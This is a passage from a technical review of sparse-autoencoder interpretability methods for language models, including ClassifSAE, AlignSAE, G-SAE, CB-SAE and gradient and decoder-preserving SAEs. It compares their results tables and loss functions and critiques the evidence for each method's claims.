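| ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32.4% |
| HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59.1% |
| TopK SAE | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 | 35.5% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 9.7% |

The first column is the share of texts that keep their label when a reconstruction from the 20 concepts replaces the hidden state. Label flips are the share of texts whose label changes when one concept is ablated, among texts where that concept is active. For concept similarity, a separate sentence encoder compares the texts that activate the same concept. The score is how many standard deviations more alike they are than random pairs from the dataset.

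ClassifSAE beats the plain SAE on all four measures. HI-Concept flips more than twice as many labels, but it was trained to optimise a similar measure, and its concepts group texts that have little in common. The flip rate also doesn't account for how often a concept is active. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average activation frequency suggests that ablating a typical ClassifSAE feature changes about 1% of all labels, and ablating a typical HI-Concept concept about 15%. A user who wants the few directions with the largest overall effect would still choose HI-Concept.

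The average hides large differences between datasets. These are the label flips for GPT-J:

| Dataset | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.5% | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| TweetEval Offensive | 17.5% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 7.8% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| IMDB | 6.1% | 2.1% | 59.3% |

Without AG News, the plain SAE would average 10.5% on GPT-J and ClassifSAE 7.9%, so the advantage of joint training on this model comes from that one dataset. HI-Concept's lead on GPT-J comes from two datasets.

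Across models, the pattern is clearer:

| Model | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 3.4% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 2.0% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-J | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.6% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% |

In the four smaller models, ClassifSAE flips at least three times as many labels as the plain SAE. In the three larger ones the gap is small, and on Mistral the plain SAE flips slightly more. All results come from a single random seed, so differences as small as those on Mistral and Llama mean little.

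Some of the plain SAE's good results on large models may come from poor reconstruction, which would count in ClassifSAE's favour. The experiment ablates a concept in the reconstruction rather than the original hidden state, and a poor reconstruction may lie so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change flips it. On both GPT-J and Llama, the plain SAE had its highest flip rate on the dataset where it recovered the fewest labels. For Llama on TweetEval Sentiment, it flipped 28.8% of labels but had recovered only 70.5% of them before ablation, below the team's own minimum of 80%.

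The paper also says that ClassifSAE has the highest concept similarity for every combination of model and dataset. Its detailed results contradict this in six of the 28 cases, three of them on IMDB. On Llama, even ConceptSHAP's average is slightly higher, at 0.39 against 0.37. But ClassifSAE scores higher than the plain SAE in 24 of the 28 cases.

### Separating the classifier from the penalty

ClassifSAE makes two changes to a plain SAE, and either could explain its results. To separate their effects, Le Bail and colleagues trained versions with neither change, one or both. In versions without the joint classifier, they used logistic regression to select the features after training, as in the baseline. They measured the effect of ablation by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. If ablation changes the probabilities of three labels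 from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3.

The joint classifier clearly increased the effect of ablating a feature, especially in larger dictionaries, so individual features mattered more to the output. The penalty mainly made features more coherent, as measured by concept similarity, which was highest with the penalty alone. Using both gave the best compromise, and using neither gave the worst scores on both measures. The team ran this test only with Pythia-1B on AG News, where ClassifSAE has an unusually large lead over the plain SAE in label flips (22.1% against 2.9%).

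Someone who only wants coherent features could therefore add the penalty to an ordinary SAE and select features afterwards. Some of the gain in coherence may also come from the features being active less often. A feature active on a tenth of the articles can cover a single subtopic, but a concept active on 59% of them must cover at least three of the four equally common topics in AG News. The paper doesn't raise the thresholds of the plain SAE's features until they are equally rare, which would show how much of the difference is due to rarity alone.

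A second experiment with Pythia-1B on AG News suggests that the classifier changes how accuracy falls as features are ablated. The team assigned each feature to the label it was most associated with, then ablated 25%, 50%, 70% and finally all of the features for one label, starting with the most active. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as they ablated more features. With the plain SAE, it fell less at first, but the total drop was about the same once they had ablated all of the label's features.

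The plain SAE's selected features therefore also contained the relevant information, but redundantly, so when one was removed, others compensated. In this case, joint training seems mostly to have spread the same information over features with less overlap, rather than finding information that selection after training would miss. That is a real improvement for users who ablate features one at a time, but it may not justify training a new dictionary if they are willing to ablate a whole group.

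The team also trained ClassifSAE separately at each layer of Pythia-1B and GPT-J, using one dataset for each model. The reserved features could generally recover a smaller share of labels at earlier layers, where the model has not yet gathered information about the whole text at one token. Most of the results above come from the second-to-last block, so they concern concepts that the model has nearly turned into an answer.

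### Whether the language model uses these features

ClassifSAE takes its target labels from the language model, so its standard for relevance is stricter than agreement with human labels. But a feature can predict the model's answer even if the model doesn't use that feature.

In one example from the paper, Pythia-1B classified a news agency report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as "World" instead of "Sports". Three reserved features were active, two associated with sports and one with world news. The world news feature responded strongly to the agency's tag, "(AFP) AFP", at the start of the report. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that the tag led the model to the wrong label. This is plausible and would be useful to know, but they infer it from the activations and a gradient-based estimate of which words caused them, rather than testing it by removing the tag.

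Joint training could produce such a feature even if the model did not use the tag. The classifier takes the feature activations as input, so its gradient reaches the encoder but not the decoder. This gradient affects when a feature is active, while only the reconstruction loss trains the feature's decoder direction.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first, which is the only one the later layers use, is 1 if the model is about to answer "World" and −1 otherwise. The second records whether the text has the agency's tag. The model answers "World" for 90% of tagged texts and 20% of the others, so the tag helps predict the answer, and the classifier may train a feature that detects the tag. If this is the only feature, the decoder reconstructs best by returning the average hidden state of the tagged texts when the feature is active and that of the other texts when it is not. The first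 number is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for tagged texts and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the others. Ablating the feature on a tagged text therefore flips the label, even though the later layers don't use the tag.

A real dictionary has other features that could represent the answer itself, and the reconstruction loss favours learning them. But the experiments set every feature outside the reserved part to zero, and only about two reserved features are active on a typical text. A high flip rate therefore shows that a feature's decoder direction affects the answer, but not that the concept that activates the feature affects it. Editing the text, for example by deleting the tag, and checking whether the model's label changes would test this directly.

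ClassifSAE takes the split code from Ding and colleagues but omits the inhibition term, the loss that removes label information from the unreserved features. A copy of the "World" signal could therefore remain in those features without hurting the classifier. The experiments wouldn't detect the copy because they zero the unreserved features. In the complete hidden state, the copy might compensate for an ablated feature, so the flip rates could overstate the effect of intervening in the running model. Training a second classifier on the unreserved features would show how much label information they still contain.

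### Missing comparisons with general dictionaries

The plain SAE in these experiments learned from the same small datasets as ClassifSAE. It is more common to select features from a large public dictionary, as Gallifant and colleagues did with Gemma 2. Le Bail and colleagues cite that work but don't use such a dictionary as a baseline. A public dictionary might have done better than their plain SAE, since it would have learned from far more varied text. But fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, so a public dictionary may fit them badly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would be a good model for testing this, because its weights stayed fixed and Llama Scope covers the closely related base model.

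A dictionary trained without a task also lets the user change the question later. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an ordinary SAE with 6,144 features on a BERT model that classifies AG News. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks the features by the model's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them. For instance, a user can find the features with the largest share of activating texts that the model labels "Business" when the correct label is "Sci/Tech".

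ClassifSAE is not trained to distinguish a correct "Business" from a mistaken one, because its classifier receives the same target for both. Five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer generally found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the SAE because they could not understand certain features. Kerrigan and colleagues did not compare their features with jointly trained ones.

Le Bail and colleagues trained a new ClassifSAE for every model and dataset. This takes little time once the hidden states are stored. For GPT-J on AG News it took 14 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 56 minutes for HI-Concept, which has to run the model's last layers during training. But the test texts always came from the same collection as the training texts. A feature for a news agency's tag could help on those texts but would be useless on articles from another source. Two of the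 four datasets cover sentiment, one in film reviews and one in tweets. Training the reserved features on one and testing them on the other, with Mistral or Llama so that the model's weights stay the same, would show whether the features represent sentiment or only patterns specific to one dataset.

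## Assigning named concepts to fixed features during training

ClassifSAE trains its reserved features to predict a label, but someone still has to read texts to find out what each feature means. If the user knows in advance which concepts matter, training can assign each one to a fixed feature. The user then knows, for example, that feature 5 stands for "employer" and can read it or steer with it without having to search for it. But the user has to supply labels for every concept before training, and concepts without labels don't get an assigned feature.

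### Two stages and five losses in AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tried this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and fine-tuned the model to answer questions about them. They then froze the model and trained an SAE on the hidden state at the last token of each question. The SAE has 100,000 ordinary features, called free features, and six slots, one for each relation, or kind of fact a question can ask for. The "employer" slot should be active whenever a question asks for anyone's employer.

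In the first stage, which lasts 100 epochs, the SAE only learns to reconstruct hidden states. The second stage lasts 500 epochs and uses the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decorr}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The first two terms are the usual squared error and an L1 penalty. For the other three, let $s_r$ be the activation of the slot for relation $r$, and $u_j$ the activation of free feature $j$.

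- *Binding* trains the correct slot to be the most active one, which prevents a relation from ending up in the wrong slot or spread over several: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} = -\log\big(e^{s_r}/\sum_q e^{s_q}\big)$, where $r$ is the correct relation. With slot activations of 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the loss is 0.29 if the first relation is correct and 2.29 if the second is.
- *Decorrelation* prevents free features from carrying a copy of what the slots represent: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{decorr}} = \sum_r\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(s_r, u_j)^2$, with the covariances taken over a batch of questions.
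- *Answer prediction* is meant to prevent a slot from being a mere flag that says nothing about the answer: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = \mathrm{CE}(V_r(s_r), t)$, where $t$ is the first token of the correct answer and $V_r$ is a small network that sees only the activation of the correct slot.

The answer loss requires a single number to identify one of 341 universities or 327 companies, which is almost impossible. Its final value of 3.41 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token ($e^{-3.41} \approx 0.03$). The slots therefore contain little information about the particular answer.

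The L1 penalty covers only the free features, so silencing a slot doesn't lower it. The binding loss also penalises a slot that fails to activate when it should. Together, these should protect the slots from feature absorption.

The decorrelation loss matters because the gradients of the binding and answer losses reach only the encoder, as in ClassifSAE, so neither loss trains the decoder. Suppose questions about employers add the vector $3\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state, and a free feature already supplies $3\mathbf{v}$ whenever such a question appears. The "employer" slot can then activate on exactly the right questions with a decoder direction of zero. Reconstruction and binding would both be perfect, but steering with the slot would do nothing. The decorrelation loss penalises the free feature for being active on the same questions as the slot, which pushes the slot to supply $3\mathbf{v}$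 itself.

### Swapping one relation for another

Yang and colleagues measure slot accuracy as the share of questions on which the correct slot is the most active, averaged over the six relations. Guessing would score 0.17. At layer 6 of 12, accuracy was 1.00 on test questions and 0.91 on questions from templates that the SAE had not seen. One such template asks for a person's "alma mater", where the training questions ask where the person went to college. (Some of the new templates are closer to the old ones. "Which college did she attend?" becomes "Which university did she attend?")

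To test whether the slots also control the model, the team asked the model about one relation and added $\alpha$ times the decoder direction of another relation's slot to the hidden state. A swap counts as successful only if the model gives the exact fact for the new relation. In one example, the model answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964". Adding the university slot's direction with $\alpha = 2$ changed the answer to "Wesleyan University", which was correct for that person.

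At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Some failed swaps still gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university. Including the successful swaps, the model gave the right kind of answer in about 96% of all swaps at strength 2 and 87% at strength 10. The team suggests that stronger steering moves the model to the right kind of answer more reliably, but they base this only on the failed swaps, of which 83% gave the right kind of answer at strength 10 and 75% at strength 2.

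Two of the paper's appendices give a success rate of 94.8%, which the main text doesn't support. Both tables that report the result give 84.7%, and the tests of different strengths peak at 85%. The paper describes the swap both as adding the new slot's direction to the hidden state and as turning the old slot off and the new one on, then using the rebuilt state. This difference can't explain the gap, because the paper gives 85% for both methods. The 94.8% may come from a different run, and 85% is the safer number to use.

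The results were much worse at the first layer, where slot accuracy was 0.24 and swaps succeeded only 4% of the time. The squared reconstruction error there, however, was about a thousandth of the error at layer 6. Some of that difference may only reflect the size of the hidden states, which usually grow from layer to layer and which the team did not rescale.

### Removing one loss at a time

Yang and colleagues also trained versions each omitting one of the three supervised losses. For each version, they report the swap success at the strength that worked best.

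| Version | Slot accuracy, unseen templates | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2 |
| No binding | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation | 0.69 | 0.05 | 10 |
| No answer prediction | 0.17 | 0.72 | 100 |

Without the binding loss, nothing connects a relation to a particular slot, so accuracy is at chance. Without decorrelation, the slots still recognised the relation in 69% of questions, but only 5% of swaps worked. This fits the earlier example, in which free features carry the relation and the slot's decoder direction adds nothing. A user who checked only the slots' activations would have missed most of the problem.

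The last row is hard to explain. Slot accuracy fell to chance when the team removed the answer loss, even though they kept the binding loss, which directly rewards what slot accuracy measures. Swaps mostly still worked, so the decoder directions must have been roughly right. The drop could come from an unstable training run rather than from removing the answer loss, and several runs with different random seeds would help settle this. The best strength of 100 isn't necessarily a drawback. Strength multiplies the length of the decoder direction, so a large strength with a short direction may move the hidden state no further than a small strength with a long one.

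A separate experiment left out the unsupervised first stage.

| Measure | Without first stage | With first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Sparsity loss | 0.268 | 0.021 |
| Slot accuracy, training questions | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Slot accuracy, held-out questions | 0.970 | 0.954 |

Unsupervised training first therefore gave a better, much sparser dictionary with less redundant free features, but it did not make the slots more accurate on new questions. The slots' task is simple enough to learn from scratch, so a user who wanted only the slots could apparently skip the first stage. The team did not report swap success for this comparison, so the first stage may still help with steering.

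### Independent labels in G-SAE

AlignSAE's binding loss makes the slots compete, which suits questions that ask for exactly one fact. It wouldn't suit a text that is both toxic and written in the style of Shakespeare. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, instead give each slot its own yes-or-no label. Their guided SAE, or G-SAE, passes activations through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and adds the binary cross-entropy

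$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big(y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\big)$$

to the reconstruction loss with equal weight. Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $f_i$ is the activation of slot $i$ and $y_i$ is the label. Training runs on individual tokens. If only the whole text has a label, every token in it gets that label, so even "the" in a toxic comment counts as toxic. The team expects such errors to average out, because "the" is just as common in harmless texts.

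Training a single slot this way is almost the same as training a linear probe by logistic regression, except that the reconstruction loss also affects the weights and a TopK step comes before the sigmoid. There is therefore little reason to expect a slot to detect its concept better than a probe trained on the same labels. The slot's main advantage over a probe is its decoder direction. Härle and colleagues compare G-SAE's detection with that of an ordinary SAE, but not with that of a probe.

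The team trained their SAE on Llama 3 8B with 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. The best single feature for each concept had an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 in an ordinary SAE, which needed 41 features to reach 0.86. The gain was smallest for toxicity, where accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The team suggests toxicity is too broad for one feature and that separate features for hate speech and profanity might work better.

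The team also introduced a score for how far a concept is confined to one feature, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS):

$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0\cdot\frac{2(a_0 - a_1) + (1 - g)}{2}.$$

In this formula, $a_0$ is the accuracy of the best feature, $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after removing that one, and $g$ is the average gain in accuracy from adding more features to the best one. A perfect feature with no substitutes scores 1. G-SAE raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.52. The scale is a little misleading because a dictionary with no information about the concept would score 0.25, with $a_0 = a_1 = 0.5$ and $g = 0$.

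The steering tests aimed to reduce toxicity, make text more Shakespearean, do both at once, or reduce privacy violations. Each method's score was the average of a classifier's rating of the concept and a language model's rating of the writing.

| Method | Toxicity | Style | Both | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec, a steering vector from labelled data | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
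| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE beat the ordinary SAE on all four tasks, but its lead over the much simpler DiffVec was clear only for style and privacy. The team attributes G-SAE's performance to a term that adjusts the steering strength to how strongly the concept is already present. That can't explain the results for steering toxicity or style alone, because the team fixes the term at 1 when steering a single concept.

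The labels can also be introduced later, by further training a finished SAE. This gave higher FMS values than using the labels from the start (0.46 against 0.37 for Shakespearean style), but worse reconstruction. In AlignSAE, however, the unsupervised stage improved reconstruction. The two setups differ too much to establish which order is better in general.

### Adding only the missing concepts

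A trained dictionary may already have good features for some of the concepts on the user's list. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) keep those features and train new ones only for the missing concepts. They worked with vision encoders, which turn images into vectors for models such as LLaVA that answer questions about images.

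They first checked what an SAE with 65,536 features had learned from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling tool, gave each feature the best-fitting name from a list of concepts. When the list contained 1,197 visual concepts, the tool assigned 96% of the names to at least one feature. The share was 73% for a list of 4,729 concepts related to the SAE's training images and 28% for a list of 20,000 common English words. These shares probably understate what the SAE had learned, because each feature gets only one name and a concept counts as missing if a near-synonym always fits slightly better.

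The method, called CB-SAE, has four steps.

1. Score every feature for interpretability, using how well its CLIP-Dissect name fits, and for steerability, using how closely the model's output matches that name when the feature is amplified.
2. Delete the features with the lowest combined scores. The main experiments keep 30,000 features and freeze them.
3. List the user's concepts that have no feature among those kept, and add a slot for each.
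4. Train the new slots to restore the reconstruction quality lost by the deletions and to represent their concepts.

Nobody has to label images by hand, because a small CLIP model estimates how strongly each concept is present in each picture. One loss trains the slots' encoder to match these estimates. Another trains their decoder: it passes the rebuilt vector through the concept encoder a second time and compares the result with the same estimates,

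$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = E_{\text{cb}}(\hat{\mathbf{v}} - \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the rebuilt vector. If the picture shows a staircase, the rebuilt vector must therefore look like "staircase" to the encoder. This addresses the gap in AlignSAE and ClassifSAE, whose labels never reach the decoder directly. The benefit was small, however. Steerability rose by 2.9% with this loss.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models, and they break down the sources of these gains for LLaVA.

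| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| CB-SAE as a whole | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Deleting low-scoring features automatically raises the average score, and the kept features alone score 0.238 and 0.263. The new slots are more interpretable than the kept features but steer slightly worse, so they lower average steerability. They are still useful because they cover concepts that the kept features don't. Their interpretability scores are also partly circular, since a CLIP model supplied their training targets and a larger CLIP model scored them.

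### Anchoring a concept with 83 labels

Labels are the main expense of all these methods unless a model can supply them. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested how few are enough. They did not use an SAE or a language model. Their small autoencoders compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a code $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ of four or five numbers with a total length of 1. Before training, they chose a direction $\mathbf{v}$ for red, the first coordinate. On examples labelled as red, they added the loss

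$$\Omega = 1 - \hat{\mathbf{z}}\cdot\mathbf{v},$$

which is zero when the code points exactly along $\mathbf{v}$. A separation loss on all examples keeps the codes from crowding together. For concepts that need more than one direction, another loss penalises the parts of the code outside a chosen set of coordinates. The team used it to place bright colours in a plane, where they formed a colour wheel.

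About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label "red". These were enough to assign red to the chosen direction $\mathbf{v}$ because similar colours already get similar codes, so moving a few reds towards $\mathbf{v}$ also moves the others. Subtracting the code's component along $\mathbf{v}$ then raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other tested colours unchanged.

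Deleting red permanently was harder. When the team set the weights of the first coordinate to zero, the error rose to 0.33 for red but also to 0.34 for cyan, presumably because the autoencoder had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis. In a second design, an extra loss pushed all colours away from the red axis, while the labelled examples still pulled red towards it. Deleting the coordinate then affected only red. The team chose the models behind these results from 60 training runs for each design, partly for their selectivity.

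The extra loss serves much the same purpose as decorrelation in AlignSAE. In both experiments, labels were enough to put a concept in its assigned place, but a clean intervention also required a loss that kept other information out of that place or kept copies of the concept from forming elsewhere.

It is unclear whether such a small share of labels would be enough for an SAE on a language model. Red is a compact region of a three-dimensional space, while a concept like toxicity takes many forms that may have little in common in the hidden state. Labelling a few insults might therefore not teach the feature to respond to threats. A small percentage can also still mean many labels, since an SAE that trains on a billion tokens would need about 860,000 labelled tokens per concept at the same rate.

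### What a slot reveals about the language model

The main objection to concept slots is that they may show only what the supervision put there. If training rewards feature 5 for being active on questions about employers, finding it active on those questions isn't a discovery about GPT-2. Yang and colleagues concede that their training imposes the slots, but note that without supervision, nothing pushes a single feature to represent exactly one of the chosen concepts. The same objection applies to G-SAE, where the assigned feature was the most informative one for all 26 concepts. That shows the training worked, but the language model itself may spread toxicity over many directions or have no single concept of it.

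High slot accuracy shows that the relation can be read from the hidden state, which a linear probe would also show. A slot for an arbitrary concept, such as "asks about a birth city or an employer", would probably be just as accurate. None of these experiments includes such a slot, although it would show how much of the accuracy is due to the training alone.

Supervision can't produce every result, though. The same losses failed at AlignSAE's first layer and succeeded at layer 6, so the difference must come from the hidden states. The successful swaps are stronger evidence, because the slot adds the same "employer" direction for everyone, yet GPT-2 outputs the right company for each person. One fixed direction can't store all those answers, so the later layers must combine it with information the model has stored about the person. This suggests that GPT-2 uses something like a direction for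 the requested relation, at least after fine-tuning on these questions. It doesn't show that the slot matches how the model itself divides up the relations. A plain difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of question might work as well, but the team doesn't report that comparison for these swaps.

Accuracy and control differed widely on a second task, in which the model had to follow two relations in a row, such as naming the boss of someone's neighbour. Across 20 relations, the correct slot was the most active at both steps 100% of the time, but swaps succeeded only 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one hidden state isn't enough because the second answer depends on information the model has already spread over many tokens.

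They also use slot accuracy to study how the model learns this task. Accuracy rose from 38% after 10 epochs of the model's training to 100% after 40, well before the model could answer new questions. The objection applies less here, because the supervision is the same at every stage and only the model changes. The result supports the claim that the relations became easier to read from the hidden state, but it is weaker evidence for the team's further claim that the model itself reorganised them into separate features.

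How much this matters depends on the purpose. Researchers who want a reliable control for a known concept can judge a slot by whether steering works and what else it changes. But a list of concepts they wrote themselves can't show them which concepts a model uses.

### Longer lists and real text

AlignSAE's best results come from a small model, GPT-2, tested on invented people with questions built from templates. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrase the questions, but excluded those results because many of the rephrased questions were too indirect for GPT-2, such as one asking for the calendar date that marks someone's "arrival". GPT-2's weakness also limits the check on side effects. A language model rated the coherence of GPT-2's free writing at 1.0 out of 5 even without steering, so steering could not have lowered the score.

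In a test with 91 relations from Freebase, a public database of facts, slot accuracy was still 96% on familiar questions. On new questions, the right slot was the most active 76% of the time, which is far above chance but below the 91% for six relations. The team reports no swaps for this test. G-SAE shows that slots can work on a larger model and on real text, but only for 26 concepts. Härle and colleagues warn that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical, and they found that some slots also respond weakly to related concepts. CB-SAE handles thousands of concepts, but only because CLIP can estimate how well any phrase fits an image. For language models, another model would have to label the text, and its mistakes would affect what each slot represents.

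## Training features on what the model's output depends on

Changing an SAE's training loss can make its features relevant without concept labels. The new loss trains the SAE to keep the information that the language model's later layers use, instead of whatever varies most in the hidden state. Researchers have tried several such losses. Some still train the SAE to reconstruct the hidden state, while others hardly do.

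### High variance and low importance

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) randomly changed GPT-2's hidden states and found that the size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect on next-token prediction. Changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction.

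Suppose a hidden state has two perpendicular directions that vary independently around zero. The first has a variance of 9, but the later layers don't use it. The second has a variance of 1, and the output depends entirely on it. If the SAE has room for only one direction, dropping the first gives an average squared error of 9, while dropping the second gives an error of 1. Training to minimize this error therefore keeps the first direction, so the SAE explains 90% of the hidden state's variance but none of the variation in the output.

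*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) examines the first principal component of the hidden state at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. This component mostly separates the first token of a text, where it is enormous, from all the others. Replacing it on the other tokens with its value from an unrelated text changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 components. A standard SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. It also had 593 features in a cluster whose only obvious common property was that they pointed away from this direction, while an SAE trained on the model's output had two features in that region.

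A dominant direction may also make the important features less reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which one principal component explains at least 93% of the variance. In TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for these models, the 50 most important features recurred in other SAEs 7 to 53 percentage points less often than features in general. But in ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top features recurred. Those dictionaries also learn by reconstruction, so the dominant direction can't fully explain the lower recurrence in the others.

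### Gradient SAEs

The smallest departure from the standard design keeps the reconstruction loss and changes which features may be active. A TopK SAE picks the features with the largest values $a_i$. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE picks those with the largest scores

$$s_i = a_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\ell|\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the language model's next-token loss. The second term is the familiar gradient estimate of what ablating the feature would do, without its sign, so a feature that hurts the prediction counts as much as one that helps. The selected features keep their original values $a_i$.

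Suppose the unused direction in the example has an activation of 3 on some token and the used direction has an activation of 1. The gradient along the unused direction is zero, so its score stays at 3. If $\beta$ times the gradient along the used direction is 4, that feature's score is 5 and the SAE selects it. However, the loss is still squared error, which training can reduce by turning the selected feature towards the unused direction. Selection works against this, because the feature's score falls as it turns.

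The team set $\beta$ to 100,000 in its main experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The dot products averaged only around 0.000025, so the gradient term typically counted about two and a half times as much as the activation alone. Reconstruction was about as good as with TopK, and the model's predictions degraded slightly less. With 32 active features per token, 34% of the dictionary was dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The paper claims fewer dead features than other designs in general, but in its own experiments the end-to-end SAE had only 29%.

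The clearest gain was in steering. On average, steering with a gradient SAE feature raised the probability of that feature's top logit-lens tokens over five times as much as steering with a TopK feature did, and unrelated tokens gained less probability. The average was higher because fewer features had no effect; the strongest features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong. Someone who already filters features by output score would therefore get more usable candidates from a gradient SAE, but probably not better ones.

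Three human raters found the features about as interpretable as those of TopK. The method may cause more feature splitting, since its decoder directions were more similar to their nearest neighbours than those in the other designs. Another drawback is that the formula depends on the next-token loss, so determining which features are active requires the actual next token and a backward pass through the model. This is acceptable for analysing finished texts but awkward for monitoring a model while it writes.

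### Decoder-preserving SAEs

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, changes the loss itself. The aim is that anything a linear probe could read from the original hidden states should still be readable from the rebuilt ones, after refitting the probe. The probe here is a ridge regression, which predicts a number for each token and penalises large weights. If the rows of $X$ are the hidden states of $n$ tokens, the fitted predictions for any list of target values $\mathbf{y}$ are $K_X\mathbf{y}$, with

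$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix $K_X$ doesn't depend on the targets, so it describes every possible readout at once. The loss compares it with the matrix for the rebuilt states $\hat X$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X - \hat X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X - K_{\hat X})Y\|_F^2}{\|K_X Y\|_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

Each column of $Y$ is one list of targets. When no task is specified, the targets are random, which treats all readouts equally. A task prior adds targets from a chosen family so that damage to them counts more. The first term is still needed because rotating all the hidden states together would leave every refitted readout intact but give the later layers input they can't use.

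In the two-direction example, dropping a direction with variance $s$ adds a readout cost of $\big(s/(s+\lambda)\big)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.81 for the unused direction and 0.25 for the used one. The gap has shrunk from a factor of 9 to about 3, but training would still keep the wrong direction. Deshpande proves that when the only constraint is the number of directions, treating all readouts equally never changes which directions are worth keeping. A task prior can change this by giving some readouts more weight. If readouts of the used direction count four times as much, the readout cost of dropping it rises to 1.00 and training keeps it.

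The main language-model experiment had no task prior. Deshpande trained BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small's activations after block 8, with 16,384 features and an average of 32 active per token. There were three pairs of SAEs, and the standard and decoder-preserving versions in each pair shared starting weights and data. Deshpande set the weight $\gamma$ to the smallest value that, in an earlier trial, cut readout distortion by at least 10% while raising reconstruction error by no more than 1%.

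On new text, the decoder-preserving SAEs had 10.6% to 11.4% less distortion and very slightly better reconstruction. About two thirds of random readouts clearly improved, and 9% to 10% clearly got worse. Each training step took 21% longer, not counting the language model's computation. A larger $\gamma$ cut distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

Deshpande warns that the guarantee covers only refitted readouts. It doesn't imply that the model's later layers, whose weights stay frozen, can use the rebuilt states, or that a concept becomes concentrated in a few features. Tests of both support the warning:

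- When the rebuilt states replaced the originals, predictions on ordinary web text were 1% to 3% closer to the original model's in KL divergence than with the standard SAE. But accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something.
- On 113 labelled tasks with Pythia-160M, classifiers that used five selected features had an AUROC about 0.004 lower than with the standard SAE. This comparison used only one pair of SAEs.

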